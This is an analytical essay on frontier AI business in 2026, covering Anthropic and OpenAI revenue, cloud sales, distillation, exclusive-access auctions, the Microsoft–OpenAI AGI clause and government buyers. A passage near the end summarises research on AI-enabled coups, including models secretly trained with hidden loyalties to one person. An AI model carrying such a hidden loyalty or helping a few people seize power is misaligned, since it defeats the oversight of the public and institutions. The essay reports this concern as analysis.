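Anthropic and OpenAI together sold about $27 billion of AI in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses probably paid about 70% of that, and consumers paid nearly all the rest. Advertisers still pay OpenAI very little, though they provide most of Google's revenue.

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus. OpenAI's come from an interview with its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and from an investor call that a source described to reporters. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report, combines the two companies' figures.

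| Source of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $16.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Businesses | At least 80% | About 50% |
| Consumer subscriptions | At most 20% | About 47% |
| Advertising | None | 2–3% |

Anthropic's 80% covers only businesses that pay by use. Some of the other 20% probably comes from businesses that buy subscriptions.

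The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This makes Anthropic look bigger, but probably not by much. If half of its $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue came through cloud companies, and they kept 20% of those sales, Anthropic's revenue without their share would be $15.3 billion. The cloud companies would have to keep more than 80% to bring it down to OpenAI's level.

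### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, its first year of sales, to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. More than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, notes that the count includes "prosumers", a marketing term for individuals who use a product professionally, as well as companies.

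Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year ago, including any who have since left, now spend nine times as much in total. If that ratio held for all its revenue, the customers who paid $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 paid about $12.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Customers who arrived during the year would then account for about a quarter of sales. The estimate is rough because Anthropic may calculate the ratio over a different period or group of customers.

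*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $8.3 billion in total, or $1.7 billion each on average. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) does not consider this concentration a major issue. The concentration has probably eased since August 2025, when VentureBeat reported that two customers, the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's annualised revenue, or roughly a quarter. But customers this large can bargain for discounts, and some have owners that compete with Anthropic. Microsoft owns GitHub, and SpaceX acquired Cursor in 2026.

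Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its revenue rose 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Even 47% a quarter would multiply sales nearly fivefold in a year. Mowshowitz blames the unpopular Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and problems over data retention with Claude Fable, and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Lower prices played a smaller part. New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Without these reductions, growth would have been about 52%.

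Customers also move quickly to new models. Azhar found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A developer with a disappointing model can therefore lose sales within months, even if no customer formally leaves.

### What businesses buy

Programming is the clearest use. An engineer describes a fault or a new feature in ordinary language, and a coding agent reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Each round sends more text through the model, so a business that pays by use may spend hundreds of times as much on one long programming task as on a simple question.

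Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total of about $14 billion. That share understates how much programmers matter to Anthropic, because many use Claude through other companies' tools. According to 孙, OpenAI has moved resources to its programming agent, Codex, and dropped other projects, including a video app.

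Companies also use these models for customer service. When a customer reports a missing parcel, for example, the model looks up the order, checks the refund policy and either sends a replacement or passes the case to a person. For analysis, an employee might ask a model to compare several hundred contracts or find invoices that don't match the company's accounts. Kahn lists accounting and programming among the uses behind Anthropic's growth. Friar attributes OpenAI's growth to code, cybersecurity products and Dots, an AI agent for businesses, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

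OpenAI's business revenue doubled from the second quarter to the third, while its consumer revenue rose 20%. Each supplied about half of the third quarter's $10 billion. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers, which matches the reported total of $6.7 billion. OpenAI was also making "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), so its business customers' use probably grew even faster than their spending.

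### Sales through the cloud giants

Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue, about $8 billion, came through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can start using Claude there without negotiating a new contract or sending its records to another supplier. The bank gets one bill, and its spending on Claude may count towards what it has already promised to spend with Amazon.

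The cloud company takes a fee from the sale, on top of any rent Anthropic pays it for chips. In return, Anthropic gets access to thousands of large companies that its own sales staff would take years to sign up.

Anthropic probably counts the companies that use Claude as its customers, rather than the marketplaces that sell it, since three marketplaces bring in about half of its revenue and its top five customers only a quarter. By that count its customers are fairly diverse, but many of them buy through marketplaces controlled by three of its competitors. If Amazon began to steer its customers towards its own Nova models, Anthropic could lose sales from many companies at once.

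### Customers who break the rules

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic got 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion, from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic doesn't expect to lose all of this revenue, and that the company gave no estimate of how much it might lose by enforcing its rules more strictly.

Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this money comes from distillation, in which customers train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's terms forbid this for competing models. The amount of money makes the suspicion reasonable, because a developer who wants to copy Claude's abilities must buy millions of long answers, while a fraudster who uses Claude to write deceptive emails needs very little text.

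However, the cases Anthropic has described publicly are far too small to explain the total. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At a dollar per exchange, which is probably an overestimate, they would have paid about $16 million, less than 1% of the revenue in question. Either distillation has since grown enormously or most of the rule-breaking is something else. One possibility is resale to China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A Chinese company using Claude through a reseller would break the rules even if it only used it to fix its own software.

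Anthropic has a mixed incentive to identify customers who use its models' outputs to train their own, a practice called distillation. These customers bring in revenue, but they could use the outputs they pay for to build a cheaper competitor.

### OpenAI's consumers and advertisers

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly 8.5% of them pay. It gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones in the third quarter. Excluding advertising, its consumer revenue comes to about $18 a month per paying user, assuming nearly all of them are consumers.

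OpenAI began selling ads in 2026. By the end of August, less than 200 days after the launch, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and was selling ads at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 90 cents a year for each of its 1.1 billion free users. A subscriber brings in more than 200 times as much as a free user.

Advertising to free users could quickly change who pays for frontier AI. Meta sold about $160 billion of advertising in 2024 to reach some 3.3 billion daily users, or roughly $48 per person. If OpenAI earned that much from each free user, it would make about $53 billion a year, slightly more than its total annualised revenue at the end of September. This comparison is optimistic because weekly users are worth less to advertisers than daily ones, but people often tell a chatbot what they are thinking of buying, which could make its advertising more valuable.

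Free users cost money to serve, so OpenAI has to earn something from them or treat them as a marketing expense. Anthropic has mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on businesses, and Rijo found no sign in its prospectus of plans to sell advertising.

### Google's advertisers

Google sold about $265 billion of advertising in 2024, roughly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue. ChatGPT's advertisers now spend about as much in a year as Google sold, on average, in a day and a half.

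Google sells Gemini to businesses and charges consumers for its best versions. It can show search users AI answers for free, though, because advertisers such as hotel chains and insurers pay for the ads around them. These advertisers are among the largest funders of frontier AI, but they are buying customers' attention and may not care which technology attracts it. Their spending is therefore weak evidence that anyone would pay for Google's AI itself.

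Google can keep its AI cheap or free for years as long as people keep clicking on advertisements, while OpenAI must persuade investors to cover its losses.

### Are businesses getting their money's worth?

Companies were already complaining about the cost of AI in June, when Anthropic confidentially sent regulators a draft IPO filing. That day, Sam Altman of OpenAI called concern over cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models existential, and thought some open-weight models were just as good.

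Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's revenue that spring averaged about $3.9 billion a month, so one company's mistake would have made up about an eighth of a month's revenue. The story could be true, but a second-hand anecdote about an unnamed company isn't strong evidence.

The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings below 10%, and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". But a 10% saving could be excellent if it applies to a company's total costs. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. If Claude cut such a company's total costs by 1%, the company would save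 at least ten times what it paid Anthropic. A 10% saving in one small department might not cover the bill. Bain also sells advice on how to get more out of AI, so it benefits when companies think they are getting too little.

Controlled studies usually find moderate gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers who had the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and new workers gained the most. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers across occupations such as teaching, accounting and programming, and compared their answers with official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working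 time on average, with no measurable effect on their pay or hours.

Both studies used data from before today's agents, so they probably understate what businesses can now gain. The best evidence from 2026 is customer spending. Anthropic's sales rose 47% in the quarter after the complaints in June, and its older customers had increased their spending ninefold within a year. These customers pay by use and can mostly stop at short notice, so many presumably think the results are worth the bill, although companies sometimes waste money on fashionable technology.

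They might think differently at higher prices. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester considers AI use still "partially subsidized" and expects Anthropic's pricing to change once public shareholders want predictable profits.

### How much of this revenue replaces wages?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how much of its revenue comes from customers replacing labour, replacing other software, or running trials. But the amount that comes from replacing labour can't exceed their total sales.

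At the third quarter's rate, businesses pay the two companies about $74 billion a year, or about 0.1% of the world's roughly $60 trillion of pay. In the earlier worked example, sellers charged a tenth of the wages they replaced. If all $74 billion replaced wages on those terms, AI would be doing work worth $740 billion in wages, a little over 1% of the world's pay. In the example, AI replaced 20% of pay, so business revenue would have to grow about sixteenfold to match it.

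Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst whom Fried quotes, puts business software spending outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. The two developers' sales already equal about 5% of that, and Bajarin reasonably concludes that "we are so early". But some of their revenue replaces spending on other software, as when a company cancels an older programming tool and buys Claude Code.

Customer service is the clearest example of AI replacing paid work, because some sellers charge for each completed job. The software company Intercom has charged 99 cents for every customer question that its AI agent resolves. If a human worker costs $25 an hour and resolves five questions an hour, each resolved question costs the employer $5. Intercom then receives about a fifth of the wage it replaces, and its model supplier receives only part of that. Any estimate of AI developers' revenue based on the wages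 AI could replace therefore has to subtract the share kept by companies such as Intercom.

Replacing people with AI can also go badly. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Anthropic has also warned that nobody yet knows when an AI agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

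Programming fits neither category neatly. In 2025, a business licence for GitHub Copilot cost $19 a month, while Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200. An employer that chose the Anthropic plan paid about $2,400 a year, ten times the price of an ordinary programming tool but only 1.2% of a programmer's $200,000 salary. Most such employers presumably kept the programmer and wanted more software. This supports the wage argument's claim that customers will pay far more for AI than for older software. It is much weaker evidence that they will stop paying salaries, although a company whose programmers get more done may hire fewer of them later.

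Trial spending is the hardest to measure. If customers Anthropic already had a year ago account for about three-quarters of its revenue, first-time buyers can't account for more than about a quarter. But a company that has used Claude for two years may still be experimenting when it gives agents to another thousand employees. At least 10,950 of the 11,900 customers who spend $100,000 a year reached that level within the past twelve months, so most have not yet had to justify spending this much in a second annual budget.

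## Who would bid most for the strongest systems

Anthropic and OpenAI sell most of their models to anyone who will pay, so a bank that rents Claude knows that competing banks can too. A developer with a system far better than anyone else's could still sell to everyone, but it could also charge a few customers much more and turn the rest away. Or it could keep the system and use it to speed up its own research or to compete with the drug companies and trading firms that would otherwise be its customers.

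Which of these pays best depends largely on what a customer would lose if a competitor got the system instead.

### Paying to keep a system from a rival

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales that leave the losing bidders worse off than if there had been no sale. Its main example is the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union, including 176 intercontinental missiles.

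Suppose owning a system would add 10 to company A's profits, and A would lose 15 if its rival B owned it. In an ordinary auction, A would bid up to 10. But if A is sure that B will get the system otherwise, it is choosing between gaining 10 and losing 15, so it will bid up to 25. If it has to pay the full 25, it ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had built the system.

A will bid this much only if it believes B will get the system otherwise. So in the auction that earns the seller the most, the seller announces that if any company refuses to take part, the system will go to the rival that would hurt that company most.

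With this threat, the seller can even charge companies that don't get the system. If B is in the same position as A, the seller can earn 25 by selling to one of them, or 30 by charging each of them 15 for a promise to sell to neither. Not selling earns more whenever the buyer's gain is smaller than the harm to everyone else. If owning the system were worth 20, the seller could get 35 for it and would sell.

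Ukraine did something similar. The United States and Russia had no use for its old missiles but feared who else might get them. In 1994, Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling the weapons, and Russia apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

The seller doesn't need to know exactly how much each buyer wants the system. Jehiel and colleagues give an example with two buyers, where the winner's gain and the loser's harm can each be anything from 0 to 1. The best auction earns the seller about 1.11 on average, compared with 0.42 if losing did no harm. The seller also sets a higher minimum price, 0.75 instead of 0.5, so it sells less often.

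Buyers have some defences. They could all refuse to take part, though each would then be tempted to buy the system cheaply. They could pay each other to stay out, but competition law forbids most such deals. A buyer can also sometimes leave the expense to somebody else. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that some companies do best by staying away, even though they can't escape the harm. For example, a company that mainly fears A getting the system might not bid if it expects B to outbid A anyway.

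### When selling widely earns more

Jehiel and colleagues assume a single item for sale, such as a missile, which can have only one owner. A developer can rent the same AI model to millions of customers, so the paper's numbers need some adjustment.

Suppose that when all the competing companies have the system, they pass the benefits on to their customers and their profits don't change. A company that was the only one without it would still lose 15 in profit, so each would pay up to 15 to keep up.

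| What the developer does | Earns from two competitors | Earns from five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to one of them exclusively | 25 | 25 |
| Sells to all of them | 30 | 75 |
| Charges all of them for selling to none | 30 | 75 |

At a price of 15, a company would buy the system only if it expected its competitors to buy it too, because being the only owner is worth just 10. At a price slightly below 10, every company would buy regardless of what the others do, and five companies would pay nearly 50 in total. If five competing companies would each pay 15, an exclusive sale would earn more than selling to all of them only if being the sole owner were worth over 60 rather than 10.

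The developer can also auction licences to all but one of the interested companies. If it offers four licences to five companies, each has to bid as though it might be left out. Two 1986 papers on patent licensing, by Katz and Shapiro and by Kamien and Tauman, found that auctioning licences earned a patent holder more than charging fixed fees or royalties.

Most customers don't compete with each other. A hospital in Ohio loses nothing when a law firm in Seoul rents the same model, so the developer can charge both. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year. A company that wanted Claude to itself would have to replace most of that revenue, although Anthropic would need much less compute to serve only one customer.

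Exclusive access is also worth less if it won't last. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) predicted that many other companies would match Anthropic's strongest model within six to 12 months. A five-year exclusive contract might therefore buy only a year's advantage. The buyer also has to trust that the developer won't sell the system again, or sell a slightly better one under another name.

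A shortage of chips makes selling to only a few customers more attractive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until the company had more capacity, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). A system that needed 100 times as much compute might be available only to the richest customers, even if the developer wanted to sell it to everyone.

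### The likely bidders

| Bidder | What it would gain from exclusive access | What it can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud giant | Customers who move their computing to get the system | $170–220 billion of capital spending each in 2026 |
| Rival developer | A way to catch up, and outputs to train on | Anthropic held about $131 billion before its share sale |
| Drug company | Patents that competitors would otherwise get | Roughly $10–20 billion a year on research at the largest companies |
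| Trading firm | Profits from spotting mispriced assets first | Jane Street earned $20.5 billion from trading in 2024 |
| State | A military and intelligence advantage | The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence |
| The developer itself | Faster research and products of its own | The sales it gives up |

Trading firms fit the model best. A firm that knows before anyone else that a share is too cheap can make a lot of money, but if every firm knows it, the price rises at once and the opportunity is gone. IMC, a trading firm that tested Fable 5, reported that the system did extremely well on nearly all of its trading analysis tests. But trading firms are too small to buy a frontier developer's whole output. Even twice Jane Street's 2024 revenue would be well short of Anthropic's $68 billion a year. A trading firm could more realistically buy the exclusive right to use a system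 for trading.

The same is true of drug companies. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to do parts of drug design around ten times faster, and that nine of 14 targets produced strong candidates. Clinical trials would still take years, but if design took two of the ten years needed to develop a drug, doing it ten times faster would save 1.8 years. That could be enough to get a patent first, which would keep competitors out for many years. An AI developer could sell exclusive access one disease at a time, since a company working on obesity drugs may not care who has the system for Alzheimer's.

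Cloud giants have much more money and more to fear, since they could lose customers to whoever has the system. The shares they own in the developers somewhat reduce this fear. A rival developer might bid even more, but selling to it would help the seller's most dangerous competitor. Anthropic evidently thinks some sales aren't worth making, since it built filters into Fable 5 that pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

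States most resemble the buyers in the nuclear example, because an enemy's access could matter more to them than any profit. They can also compel or forbid a sale.

The remaining bidder is the developer itself. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about 60 cents per dollar of sales, so moving a dollar's worth of compute from customers to research would have given up about $1.67 of revenue. This is worth doing if the research later brings in more than that, and it could bring in far more if automated research makes a lead grow. The developer also has advantages over any outside buyer because it doesn't have to explain to anyone what the system can do or worry that a customer will copy it. It could even enter the same businesses as its customers, and Anthropic says it is still investigating the drug candidates its designers found.

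However, a developer that stopped selling would have to pay for its chips some other way. Anthropic could hardly meet its $895 billion of commitments without customers. So developers will probably keep splitting their compute between customers and research, and give research a growing share if they think research is speeding up. Microsoft makes a similar choice as a supplier. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a June interview that it had declined to sell raw chip capacity to new AI laboratories, which would have been "easy money", according to 卜's Chinese report on the interview, *微软CEO深度访谈*. He said Microsoft was dividing its compute between cloud customers, its own products and research.

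### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft had the best-known exclusive deal in AI, but for years OpenAI could have ended the deal by announcing that it had built artificial general intelligence.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed after that. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was much too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information described in 2024, OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft better because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI looked able to pay it in full.

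OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and declaring it would let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights to its models just as they became most valuable. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might use a good model as an excuse to declare AGI too early. OpenAI had a reason to do this, because the more valuable its models became, the more it could gain by selling them elsewhere.

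The two companies rewrote the deal twice in six months. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI, but an independent panel must agree | No longer affects the payments |
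| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Where customers can use OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Microsoft's cloud, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally start on Microsoft's |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever is earlier | Not mentioned |

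Microsoft's 2025 research rights covered models "intended for internal deployment or research only", so OpenAI couldn't keep its best system from Microsoft just by not releasing it. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology for this before anyone declared AGI, it had to stay under a compute limit. OpenAI was trying to sell Microsoft access without making it a stronger competitor. OpenAI's 2026 announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has them.

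Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI ended because Amazon wanted access. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and become the only outside cloud company selling Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft thought Amazon's plan might break its contract with OpenAI, and that Nadella and Sam Altman personally negotiated the new terms.

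The research firm PitchBook (2026) puts the new limit on OpenAI's payments at $38 billion and estimates that the limit will save OpenAI $70–97 billion through 2030. That estimate depends on how much OpenAI sells, and it assumes that no AGI declaration would have ended the old payments. Microsoft no longer has to share its own revenue with OpenAI or worry about a sudden AGI announcement.

Microsoft could also be generous because it profits when OpenAI sells through other companies. It owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, so if sales through Amazon added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, a stake of that size would gain about $27 billion. Microsoft also earns a lot as OpenAI's supplier. Prior (2026), in Foreign Policy Journal, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's sales.

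This is only one deal, but it fits the arithmetic above. OpenAI needed a rich partner when it had almost no customers, and offering exclusive rights was a good way to get one. Once large companies on every cloud wanted its models, being tied to one cloud cost it too much.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer keeping a much stronger model from the public. It was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD.

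On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, and that it didn't plan to make this version generally available. The 11 named partners were the three big cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

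| Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (pieces of words) in and out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The named partners and over 40 other organisations | Free at first, then $25 and $125 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | No change announced |
| 9 June | Everyone, as Fable 5, with safeguards; Glasswing partners, as Mythos 5, with fewer | $10 and $50 |
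| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three levels of access | Depends on the model |
| Latest version, Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 and $40 |

Wider release came nine weeks later. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both models on the US government's orders, and access returned in July.

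Anthropic didn't try to get the highest price. It offered up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so participants, and the price fell as more people got access. Its competitors Google and Microsoft were among the first to get the model, but they are also its investors and suppliers, and OpenAI, another competitor, wasn't on the list.

A free offer makes sense here because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. When one company fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux is safer, so each company has a reason to wait for another to fix it. Jehiel and colleagues briefly mention that if one buyer's ownership helps the others, buyers would rather not pay at all.

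An auction would also have been a bad way to choose the participants. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, so criminals might have bid very high. A bid shows how much a buyer wants the AI model, but not how much harm the buyer would do with it. In the version of the nuclear model where buyers keep that harm private, the seller sometimes sells even though everyone together would be better off without the sale. Anthropic chose its partners based on what they maintained, and estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

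Anthropic may also have had less flattering reasons for holding the model back. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, and the company may not have had enough chips to serve everyone in April. Neither reason would make the danger less real. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

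The restriction now applies mostly to certain uses of the model. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on one test of scientific work and the restricted version scored 75.3%. A company that wants help with accounting or programming loses almost nothing by using the public version.

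### Should anyone have exclusive access?

Some researchers worry more about what the owner of exclusive access could do with it than about its price. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the government running, any of whom can refuse. Someone with enough capable AI systems could do without them.

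They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could secretly train models to serve him, and the army or the government might later use those models. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. Their remedies include independent checks for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

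*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a slower danger. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments could get their income from AI instead of from workers and taxpayers, and people would lose much of their bargaining power. Something similar happens in some oil-rich countries, where governments get most of their money from oil and have little reason to educate their people or listen to them. Norway is oil-rich and still a well-run democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine therefore want countries to strengthen democratic institutions now, and to spread AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them.

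Others, including Nadella, expect competition to spread access without much help. Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) reports that he warned in June against OpenAI and Anthropic dominating the industry. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that in a September podcast he compared today's closed models to Windows and open-weight models to Linux, and said it was good that the open models kept the closed ones in check. He advised companies to use every model without depending on any of them. He could be right, but the advice is convenient for Microsoft, which rents out many developers' models and trains its own. He began giving it in public after Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models had ended.

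In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands could itself be dangerous, because it would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few companies not to make mistakes. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks.

The record so far mostly supports the people who expect access to spread. Mythos-level ability reached the public in nine weeks, at less than half the original price, and Microsoft's exclusive rights ended six years before its licence expires. But Davidson and his colleagues worry about the models that developers keep for themselves, which competition does not spread. A group that wanted to seize power might need its advantage for only a few weeks. If automated research speeds up, the gap in ability between a developer's best internal model and the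 one it sells could also grow much larger, even if the delay before release stays the same.

Competition is an even weaker answer to Drago and Laine. If ten companies sell AI that can do everyone's job, it will be cheap and everyone will be able to use it, but employers will have no more need for workers than if one company sold it.

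## How governments buy, finance and take control of frontier AI

A government can get frontier AI by paying for it, buying shares in a developer, or using its legal power over one. States could bid very large sums for the strongest systems, but so far they have paid developers little. The US government has affected Anthropic's business far more with two official letters than with any contract.

### The Pentagon as a customer

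In June 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI a contract each with the same ceiling. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option in all four contracts (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). The contracts ran for two years (Bowden, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, 2025), so each company could expect at most about $100 million a year.

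| Compared with | Yearly amount | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| The Pentagon's budget | About $1 trillion | 0.01% |

The Pentagon could afford much more. One per cent of its budget would be $10 billion a year, or about 15% of Anthropic's sales. But it has never needed to pay that much, because developers have been eager to sell to the government cheaply. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies their chatbots for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency, and xAI Grok for 42 cents. At those prices, the companies must have wanted something other than revenue, such as officials who are used to their products.

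The Pentagon contracts also involved more than ordinary software sales. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to exchange information with the military and build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). An army has a legitimate reason to ask for this, since it needs a model that will answer questions about explosives. But refusals are also one of the main ways developers prevent misuse.

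On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on its classified networks (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. The Pentagon said it would put their systems to "lawful operational use", DW reported. Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about what the contracts forbid. Even if these agreements bring each company $1 billion a year, ten times as much as the 2025 contracts could, that would be only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

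### What Gulf states get for their money

Gulf governments have put in far more. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, nearly four times the combined ceiling of the four Pentagon contracts. The most active fund is MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so the fund's purpose is very likely not just to earn financial returns.

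Developers usually announce who took part in a funding round but not how much each investor paid.

| Investor | Developer | What it paid | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic, March 2024 | Nearly $500 million | Non-voting shares that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, October 2024 | Part of a $6.6 billion round | A small stake |
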